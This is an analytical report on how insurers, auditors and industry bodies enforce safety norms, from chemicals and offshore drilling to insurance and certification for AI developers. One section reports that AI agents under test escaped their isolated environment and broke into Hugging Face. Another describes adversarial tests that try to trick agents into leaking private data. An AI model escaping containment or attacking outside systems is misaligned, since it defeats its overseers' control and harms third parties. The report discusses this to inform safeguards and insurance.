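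Responsible Care's codes on distribution and products told members to audit their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary, so some large chemical companies may have insisted on similar standards from their distributors. King and Lenox also mention that some socially responsible investment funds rewarded companies for adopting trade associations' standards, but neither practice amounts to a requirement to join Responsible Care.

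The clearest outside demand was for certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which some members needed for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. The association offered a combined certificate, RC14001, so that one audit could satisfy both standards. Companies adopted it partly because people they dealt with around the world already recognised ISO 14001.

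Before 2005, customers and insurers that wanted to favour well-run chemical companies would have had to rely on the companies' self-assessments or on reviews by their peers. Since then they have been able to ask for a certificate from an independent auditor, though it is better evidence of a company's procedures than of its accidents or emissions.

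## What a commercial counterparty needs to enforce a safety norm

A certificate such as Responsible Care's puts little pressure on a company if none of its customers or insurers asks for it. The number of counterparties needed to change a careless firm's behavior depends on what the precautions cost, how often inspectors catch firms that skip them, and how much business is at stake.

Call the yearly cost of meeting the standard *c*. If the firm breaks the standard, inspectors find the breach with probability *q*. A share *s* of the firm's counterparties then acts on the finding, and the firm would lose *L* if all of them did. A firm that cares only about money complies when

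*c* < *q* × *s* × *L*

For example, a paint maker might have to spend $0.5 million a year to meet its industry's standard. If it doesn't comply, inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching it, and it would lose $4 million if every customer then left. If 60 percent of customers would leave, breaking the standard has an expected cost of $0.96 million (0.4 × 0.6 × $4 million), so the company complies. If only 25 percent would leave, the expected cost is $0.4 million, so it doesn't. Complying saves the company money only if more than about 31 percent of its customers would leave.

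The inequality omits several factors. Its cost term should be net of what the firm saves by having fewer accidents, like the silo company's $56,000. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail a compliant paint maker 10 percent of the time, complying reduces its chance of a penalty by only 30 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 42 percent of customers. Managers may also fear embarrassment or ignore small risks.

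The least realistic assumption is that the firm's losses grow in proportion to the number of counterparties that act. If seven of ten insurers refuse to insure a careless plant but the other three can cover it, the plant loses only any extra premium they charge. If those three also refuse, it may have to close.

### Why a counterparty would act

Legal scholars use the term "gatekeeper" for an outsider who can stop misconduct by withholding cooperation. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor profit from, such as fraud by an accountant's client. He thought liability made sense when ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and to stop it even if the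 wrongdoer looks for help elsewhere.

A counterparty's financial reason to enforce a safety norm depends on how much of the harm it would pay for. Take an insurer that earns $150,000 a year from a plant whose neglect adds a 1 percent chance each year of a $40 million accident. If the insurer would pay for all of the damage, the neglect costs it $400,000 a year on average, and it should refuse the plant or charge much more. If the policy stops at $10 million, the neglect costs the insurer $100,000 a year on average, and it still makes money from the plant.

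The law can give a company a motive to enforce a safety norm when it has none. The Erika ruling did this for oil companies by making Total pay for careless vetting. Regulators can also order a company to police the firms it deals with, a practice Van Loo describes in *The New Gatekeepers*. The company's contracts must give it the right to inspect those firms, and it must pressure or punish any that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed version would give companies power without accountability.

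### Rivals and believable threats

A counterparty may also hesitate to carry out a threat that would hurt its own business. An insurer that gets a third of its income from one customer can threaten to drop that customer, but the customer may not believe it. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, gatekeepers who screen people at the door, from chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. An oil company choosing a tanker for one voyage acts as a bouncer and can easily pick another ship. A plant's insurer is closer to a chaperone. It learns more about the plant over the years but has more to lose by dropping it.

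Smaller penalties help with this problem. NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, can raise a premium before it considers cancelling a policy, and a shipowners' club can exclude claims from one leaking hatch while covering the rest of the ship. Railroads can impose a small penalty most easily, because they can replace a bad wheel and bill the car's owner without ending the relationship.

### Standards that outsiders can trust

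The inequality doesn't guarantee that compliance makes anyone safer, because a counterparty can enforce a bad standard as effectively as a good one. For example, a chemical company with high emissions can earn a Responsible Care certificate if its management system is in order.

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members pay to meet the club's standard and in return share a good name that non-members can't use. A demanding standard makes the name worth more but puts firms off joining, while an easy one attracts members whose behaviour may soon make the name worthless. The club also has to stop members from shirking. Prakash and Potoski look for independent audits, published results and penalties, and consider a club weak if it has only the audits.

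Voluntary standards with weak enforcement may still do some good. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than similar plants without it. ISO 14001 requires audits but doesn't require plants to publish the results. One possible reason it did better than Responsible Care is that some large customers, including Ford and General Motors, told their suppliers to get certified. Selection could also explain part of the result, since plants choose whether to apply.

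### Who pays the inspector

An inspector who depends on the inspected firm for work has a reason to overlook breaches. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

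The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again, without warning, for a random 20 percent of readings.
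- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Auditors under the old system were unreliable. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the independent readings.

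Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 percent. The published averages imply that auditors had correctly reported roughly 35 percent of readings above the limits and now reported about 86 percent. If the paint maker's chance of getting caught rose by that much, the share of customers needed to make it comply would fall from 36 percent to 15 percent.

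Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors don't explain the difference. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped. The researchers also argue that spot checks alone would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

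About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

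The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The pollution board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so moderate polluters had less to fear from an accurate report. Accurate inspections changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on the results.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, with software picking each plant's auditor. Few of the industrial arrangements go that far. The shipowners' club West P&I comes close by choosing the surveyor itself, but chemical companies and shipowners pay the auditors and classification societies that judge them.

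### What the state adds or removes

A government can weaken a commercial penalty by offering the firm an alternative. If a state insurer would cover a careless plant for $200,000 a year more than a private one, losing private cover can't cost the plant more than $200,000 a year. The plant would not spend $500,000 a year on safety to keep that cover, however good the private insurer's inspections were. Russia's insurance for reflagged tankers has much the same effect. Governments can also strengthen the penalty, as the NRC does by requiring nuclear plants to carry property insurance.

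In a 1997 review of industry self-regulation, Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, the historian of INPO, argued that an industry can develop an "industrial morality", a shared sense of what its members owe the public, which leads firms to follow its norms without constant threats. But they also thought that self-regulation seldom works without backing from government or other outsiders. INPO fits both claims, so we can't tell from it how well shared morality would work without the NRC and the insurers.

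### Why counterparties cannot simply agree to refuse

The quickest way for an industry's insurers to put pressure on a careless firm would be to agree that none of them will cover it, but such an agreement may be an illegal boycott under American law.

The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no warning, reasons or hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law. The exchange had a duty under federal law to regulate its members, but that did not excuse it from letting Silver answer the charges.

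*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved an actual safety standard, the widely used boiler code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at a rival company, who sat on one of the society's committees, helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The committee's chairman wrote a reply that cast doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's design, and the rival's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

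The US Supreme Court has been more lenient when a group has little market power. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it refused to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that businesses needed the cooperative to compete. A group therefore faces the most legal risk when an expelled member would struggle to compete without it. American insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, but it does not cover boycotts.

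The usual remedy is to share information but decide separately, as oil companies do with tanker inspections. A fair procedure and open access to the inspection reports also make it harder for a ship's operator to claim that rivals have shut it out.

Counterparties put less pressure on a careless firm when they decide separately than they would by refusing jointly. The owner of a doubtful tanker may need only one oil company to accept it. If ten companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand.

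### Five arrangements compared

The table leaves out nuclear training, because the NRC provides most of the penalty there.

| Condition | Nuclear property insurance | Shipowners' clubs | Tanker vetting | Railcar interchange | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty loses money in an accident | Yes | Partly: other clubs share large claims | Yes, through reputation and sometimes liability | Yes: the accident is on its track | No regular counterparty |
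| Few substitutes | Yes | Yes for most large ships, not for the shadow fleet | Mostly | Yes | No: firms can trade without membership |
| Breaches observable | Yes, by visits and INPO's grades | Partly, by occasional surveys | Partly: crews can prepare | Yes for wheels, less so for bearings | Barely before 2005, partly since |
| Standard tracks real risk | Probably | Probably | Partly | Yes for wheels, though the limit is lenient | Weakly |
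| Refusal believable | Yes, with surcharges first | Yes, with exclusions first | Yes: other ships are available | Yes: it repairs and bills | No: no expulsions for ignoring the codes by 2000 |
| State does not undercut it | Mostly: it requires the cover | Mostly, but Russia insures reflagged tankers | Mostly, with the same exception | Yes | Yes, but it offers little support |

Responsible Care does worst on almost every row, and is the only one of the five that researchers have tested by comparing members with similar non-members. The other four look better equipped to enforce their standards, but this doesn't prove that they prevent more accidents. The conditions also come partly from these cases, so a good fit was likely.

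### A fresh case offshore

The American oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The drilling commission had wanted such a body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), but API's *The Center for Offshore Safety* lists the Center among API's services. API (2023) says the Center bases its work on RP 75, API's recommended practice for managing offshore safety.

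The Center shares safety lessons, accredits the firms that audit oil companies' safety systems, and issues certificates. A federal rule gives the audits some force. The first version, issued in October 2010, let companies use their own staff as auditors, according to the National Academies. A later version requires outside auditors from an accredited firm, according to *Latest SEMs News* from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), then the offshore regulator. The regulator must approve the body that accredits the firm.

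BSEE made the Center the first such body and, for a time, the only one. According to Offshore Magazine's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*, companies must send BSEE their audit reports, and BSEE holds them responsible for fixing any problems. A company could therefore need an auditor accredited by the Center but have no reason to join the Center or earn its certificate. Accounts of the Center mention no insurer, bank or customer that requires membership or the certificate.

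If the conditions are right, we would expect companies to take the audits seriously but take part in the rest only when it suits them. The evidence on participation roughly fits. *COS SEMS Certification*, a page by HWCG, a spill-containment consortium that holds a certificate, lists only 45 certificates issued to 24 companies since 2013. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with improving companies' safety systems but criticises its data. Non-members included Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig. The Center's reports included only 3 of the 12 work-related deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024. At least six of the nine omitted deaths involved companies outside the Center, but one happened during work for a member.

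The Center's high membership is harder to explain, because no counterparty seems to have punished companies for staying out. Its members did 78 percent of the work in American federal waters in 2024. One explanation, from Prakash and Potoski's theory, is that large companies gain more from a shared good name and can easily afford the fees. Cost mattered to other companies, since the Center changed its prices to remove what a promotional article in Hart Energy called a financial obstacle.

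Insurers were in a weak position to impose a commercial penalty. The largest oil companies can pay for even a major accident themselves, so losing insurance would not stop them drilling. At the time of the blowout, federal law also capped most operators' liability for damages at $75 million, though the cap did not apply to clean-up costs or in cases such as gross negligence. BP's spill cost tens of billions of dollars, so an insurer might have paid for only a small part of the harm from a similar accident.

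It is not clear whether the Center has made drilling safer. Spills of less than one barrel fell from 515 in 2021 to 297 in 2025, according to the *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) from the Marine Minerals Administration, which absorbed BSEE in July 2026. But the 297 spills released about nine barrels in total, so they are poor evidence about the risk of another blowout. And because the audit rule applies to both members and non-members, the Center's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

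## Insurance for AI developers and users

An insurer can influence how safely a company uses AI only if the company's policy covers AI, and during 2026 many American insurers gained the option of leaving it out. Businesses there usually carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defaming a competitor in an advertisement. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, printed Verisk's description of them:

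| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The phrase "arising out of" could make these exclusions apply broadly. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's conclusions contribute to a later injury, the insurer may refuse to pay. The example comes from a paper co-written by a company that sells an AI tool for such investigations.

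By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed with state regulators to adopt the ISO forms or their own versions. By the middle of the year, according to Rosanes, 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force across 49 states. Each record is of a filing that allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain one. AIG, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

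Other signs suggest that insurers are using their new option. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Some insurers have added "absolute" exclusions for anything involving AI. Erin Kenneally said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so it gains if they cover that risk.

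Most policies still don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that over 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs did so. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

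### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers have a particular reason to be wary of AI, because one faulty model can harm thousands of policyholders at once. Such losses are called correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms against mistakes by their AI assistants, and each firm has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the firms' losses are unrelated, about $13 million will cover the claims in 99.5 percent of years.

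Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a bad update that harms them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with a bad update. It would need access to $1 billion at all times. If investors wanted 8 percent a year for providing that money, the insurer would have to pay them $80 million a year, eight times the expected claims. Few small firms would pay a premium high enough to cover this, and the insurer may prefer to exclude AI from its policies.

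Real policyholders fall between these extremes because they use different models for different jobs. Insurers have also survived correlated losses before. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in cyber premiums, according to Trout. But exclusions and low limits in cyber policies leave more of the cost with customers.

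### Specialist policies

A few companies now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, arranges cover for AI agents with backing from Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace. Testudo, a British start-up, and Armilla, a Canadian one, also work with Lloyd's insurers.

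Cowbell plans to offer a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy will cover incidents in which an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe or inaccurate output. It can cover misdirected payments and runaway usage bills as well as claims from third parties.

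Insurers disagree about which type of policy should cover AI risks, according to Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*, which relays a Reuters report. At a conference in Philadelphia, an executive at a Berkley company said these risks fell mainly under directors' and officers' insurance, which protects managers from claims against them personally. Another speaker thought leaks of personal data belonged under cyber insurance and that some AI risks did not clearly fit any policy. A claims manager at Axa XL said that after a breach, nobody may ever know whether the attacker used AI. Exclusions that depend on AI's involvement could therefore be hard to apply.

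### From standard to claim under AIUC-1

AIUC bases its insurance on AIUC-1, its own safety standard for AI agents. One founder, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and the other, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, an AI safety research organisation. They have raised about €47 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to use an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes the standard and how a company gets certified. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, divided into 130 controls. Half of the controls are compulsory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. The controls include keeping one customer's data away from another, preventing unsafe use of connected software, and telling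 people that they are talking to an AI.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The company compares its safeguards with the standard and fixes any gaps. AIUC then tries to make the agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing private data. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 of these tests in 14 risk categories. An auditor also checks the company's policies and controls. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether the company passes, but Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says that AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

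Insurers then use the test results to help price the insurance. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) calls these results the "empirical risk profile" that insurers need. AIUC and ElevenLabs give less detail about the price than about the tests, but a hypothetical example shows how the two might connect. A hotel chain's voice agent takes 500,000 calls a year, and the tests suggest that it makes a costly mistake in four out of every 100,000. If each mistake costs $2,000, the insurer expects to pay $40,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the mistakes would save the insurer $20,000 a year, some of which it could return as a lower premium.

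Later, an update causes the agent to promise 500 guests free cancellation, and the chain honours the promise at a cost of $300 per guest. With a $25,000 deductible, the insurer pays $125,000 of the $150,000 loss if the policy covers the updated agent. At renewal, the insurer can raise the premium or require a test after every update.

An agent that passes thousands of tests may still fail many times a year. If an agent passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a random sample of its calls, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,900 (at 95 percent confidence), or about 260 failures a year for the hotel chain. AIUC models the tests on known AI failures and makes them difficult, rather than sampling calls at random, so the agent may do better with ordinary callers and worse in situations nobody thought to test.

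Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises concerns about independence. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, the agent it submits and which of the agent's tools to include. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

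AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money on a bad agent. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, writes that the certifying body "also underwrites the risk", but AIUC's announcement says that "leading insurers" offer the policy. If those insurers pay most of the claims, they have more reason than AIUC to check that its tests are strict.

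Certified companies include the coding platform Lovable, the automation company UiPath and the customer service company Intercom. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, is certified and also supplies software for AIUC-1 audits. KPMG (2026) announced that an internal agent that interviews staff to record their expertise had been certified after more than 900 tests. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in October in offering an assurance certification.

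Customers of a certified platform can also get certified quickly. ElevenLabs' customers run more than three million agents, and companies that build on its platform start with up to 75 percent of the requirements already met. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it needed less than two hours of engineering work to set up the testing for its own certificate. Certification takes less work this way, but a flaw in the platform could affect many certified agents at once.

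### What frontier developers can buy

None of these certified companies is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier developers could face much larger claims. Insurers specialising in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers' potential liabilities ran to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers benefit when developers worry about liability, but a $50 million policy from Munich Re would cover only a small share of the losses from a catastrophe.

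Brokers told the newspaper that developers carry the usual general liability and cyber policies, but did not give individual companies' limits. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest developers would be willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover for AI liabilities, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies also exclude several of the worst possibilities, including war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

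A developer without enough cover in effect self-insures, paying for accidents out of its own funds. It can also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that covers only the developer. Trout expects Google and Microsoft to use their captives if a law lets them. A captive can help a company manage its money, but it is unlikely to refuse to cover its owner.

In 2025 Trout considered which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurance any company seems able to buy. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, while OpenAI and Anthropic might go bankrupt unless investors gave them more money. Both have grown much larger since. The Wall Street Journal now describes the biggest developers as able to cover many liabilities, though a major incident could still overwhelm them.

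A small policy also gives the insurer little reason to prevent a large accident. If the policy's limit were $50 million, the insurer would pay only 0.5 percent of a $10 billion loss.

Developers buy specialist policies partly to reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has assessed their risk. Insurers often test a model before covering it, so buying even a small policy can amount to an audit. Insurance would put more pressure on developers if investors or customers refused to deal with those that lacked it.

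Directors' insurance may also put pressure on a developer, because executives care about their own money. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives after someone reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. This might make executives fix problems quickly, but it might equally make them reluctant to have problems written down, much as lawyers for cyber insurers have discouraged frank reports on breaches.

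### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. The British law firm Stewarts considers which policies might respond to such an attack in Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Its analysis concerns typical policies, because the two companies' actual contracts are private:

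| Who might lose money | How | Insurance that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Investigation, repairs, lost income | Its cyber policy | An AI exclusion, though few cyber policies have one yet |
| The developer | Claims by the victim and others | Errors and omissions or general liability | Claimants may have to show the developer was at fault; AI exclusions |
| The victim's customers | Lost data and delays | Cyber cover for a supplier's failure | The cover may be too narrow |
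| The developer's directors | Claims over how they managed or disclosed the risk | Directors' and officers' insurance | Conduct and AI exclusions |

When an escaped AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim has the clearest insurance claim, since its cyber policy normally covers unauthorised access by a person or a program. The developer would find it harder to claim, because errors and omissions cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the developer. An agent's escape probably doesn't count as one unless the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. Many policies also exclude intentional harm, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent plans an attack that no employee wanted. Stewarts argues that the company should not be treated as having intended it.

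The amount that insurers pay can depend on how they group the agents' actions into events. Suppose an attack consists of 1,000 intrusions that each cause $20,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million. The policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each event. If the whole attack is one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If every intrusion is a separate event, each loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the intrusions form four equal events, the insurer pays $19.6 million, unless the policy also has a lower annual limit.

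Before the test began, an insurer could have required the developer to have engineers from outside the project try to break out of the test environment, to block internet access by default, and to have someone watching the agents who could shut them down. It could also have reserved the right to suspend cover until the developer dealt with a hazard, as NEIL can when a nuclear plant has dangerous equipment. These are ordinary precautions, but the insurer would have needed the right to inspect the developer's internal tests. AIUC tests the version of an agent that customers use, so certifying the developer's products would not necessarily have revealed a weak test environment.

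### A compulsory $2 billion policy

Trout thinks developers will buy enough cover only if the law requires it. His employer could gain from such a law. He would apply the requirement only to the few frontier developers and to specific catastrophes, with a coverage limit of about $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude infrastructure failures, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, or widespread failures of AI agents. Insurers would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, and developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

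He contrasts this with a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million in insurance for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would probably compete for that business, but they would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use their captive insurers. He thinks such a law would make little difference to safety.

The larger policy would be hard to find. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. He expects few or no offers above about $500 million. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which he thinks the major developers could afford if an insurer were willing to sell them one.

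Trout proposes that AI developers form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear utilities did with NEIL. The developers could lend it engineers. If they refused to form one, the government would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers must provide the cover together. Trout expects the association to charge more and do less to prevent accidents, but he considers it a good second choice. Either insurer would probably have no competitors, which should also encourage it to invest in safety.

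A mutual for AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear schemes. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover and pay 5 percent, or $100 million, a year. If one of them has a $2 billion accident in the first year, premiums cover $500 million of it. If the members split the rest equally, each must pay another $300 million. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, but they would have to let close rivals examine their security and unreleased models. Software they share could also fail at several of them at once.

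### Shared claims and a federal layer

Developers could instead keep separate insurers and share only large claims, as shipowners' P&I clubs do. Suppose five developers each have their own insurer, which pays the first $100 million of a claim, and all five insurers split the rest equally. After an $800 million accident, the responsible developer's insurer would pay $240 million and the other four together would pay $560 million. As with the shipowners' clubs, an insurer could attract a careless developer by inspecting it lightly and leave the other insurers to pay 70 percent of the claim. Rules to prevent this might need an exemption from competition law, as the clubs' rules did. With so few developers, a single mutual seems simpler.

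Some catastrophes would be too large for either arrangement. Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop, which could take the form of reinsurance. Developers would pay the first part of a loss, a mutual or pool would pay the next, and the government would pay above that. This would make victims more likely to be compensated, but the government would have to charge for the risk if it wanted developers to take more care. If the federal layer faced a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $50 billion loss, free cover would be worth $50 million a year to the industry.

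Trout proposes that the government charge premiums based on risk and spend the money on safety and on managing disruption from AI. He warns that a badly designed backstop would create severe moral hazard. He suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help set the premiums, but admits that they need considerable work first.

### Pricing one developer's risk

Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers cannot price the risk of a particular AI company. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell which customers have good security, even with years of claims data. Frontier AI changes at least as quickly as cyber risk, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Insurers might therefore charge careful developers no less than careless ones.

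Trout accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that a government agency would face it too, because most of the relevant experts work for the developers. A mutual could draw on their knowledge. Insurers can also require precautions without pricing them exactly, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on a company's size and the uses of its products would make developers pay something for future accidents, which might discourage them from releasing products too quickly.

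Schwarcz and Wolff's point largely stands despite the reply about crude premiums, because a crude premium rewards a company for doing less rather than for being careful. Requiring precautions is more promising, but the insurer still has to know which ones work. Password theft is common enough for cyber insurers to learn from, but for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, insurers would have to rely on experiments, near misses such as the Hugging Face attack, and the developers' own judgement.

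Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers cope better with a risk they have thought about, even if they can't measure it well. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and handled Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts rejected exclusions the insurers had relied on. Trout's proposed mandate would name the catastrophes insurers must cover, which would at least force them to study those risks. It would do less for dangers that neither the law nor the insurers had imagined.

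The insurers might also lobby against laws that would make developers pay for more kinds of harm. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. He takes more seriously the worry that private insurers could crowd out public regulation, leaving the government without its own expertise. He notes that insurers sometimes develop safety measures that governments later adopt, as happened with airbags. But a regulator would still need engineers who could tell whether an insurer's requirements were any good, and those engineers would be hard to hire if the developers and their mutual employed most of them.

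## Certification and independent audit of AI developers

A nuclear plant that lost accreditation for its operator training would face federal inspections until the accreditation was restored. AI developers can also get certificates and invite auditors in, but they lose much less if an auditor disapproves. Nuclear accreditation combines a standard, inspectors, a board that can withdraw approval, and a regulator that acts if approval is withdrawn. By late 2026, several schemes for AI developers had some of these parts, but none had all of them.

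### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls the standard lists.

A certification firm first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the documents. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

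Suppose a developer's policy says that a senior manager must approve any model that succeeds in more than 10 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The auditor picks one model and finds that it succeeded in 14 percent, but no manager signed an approval. The company must correct this to keep its certificate. The auditor does not repeat the test or assess whether 10 percent is a sensible limit, so a model that succeeds in 60 percent of the attacks can pass if a senior manager has approved it.

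Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their AI services. Each company chooses what its certificate covers, so customers learn little about the team that trains the models from the certification of a cloud product. A developer that lost its certificate would mainly lose business from customers who ask for one. Like Responsible Care's certificate, it covers procedures rather than results, whereas AIUC-1 certification includes tests of how AI agents behave.

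### Licensed private regulators

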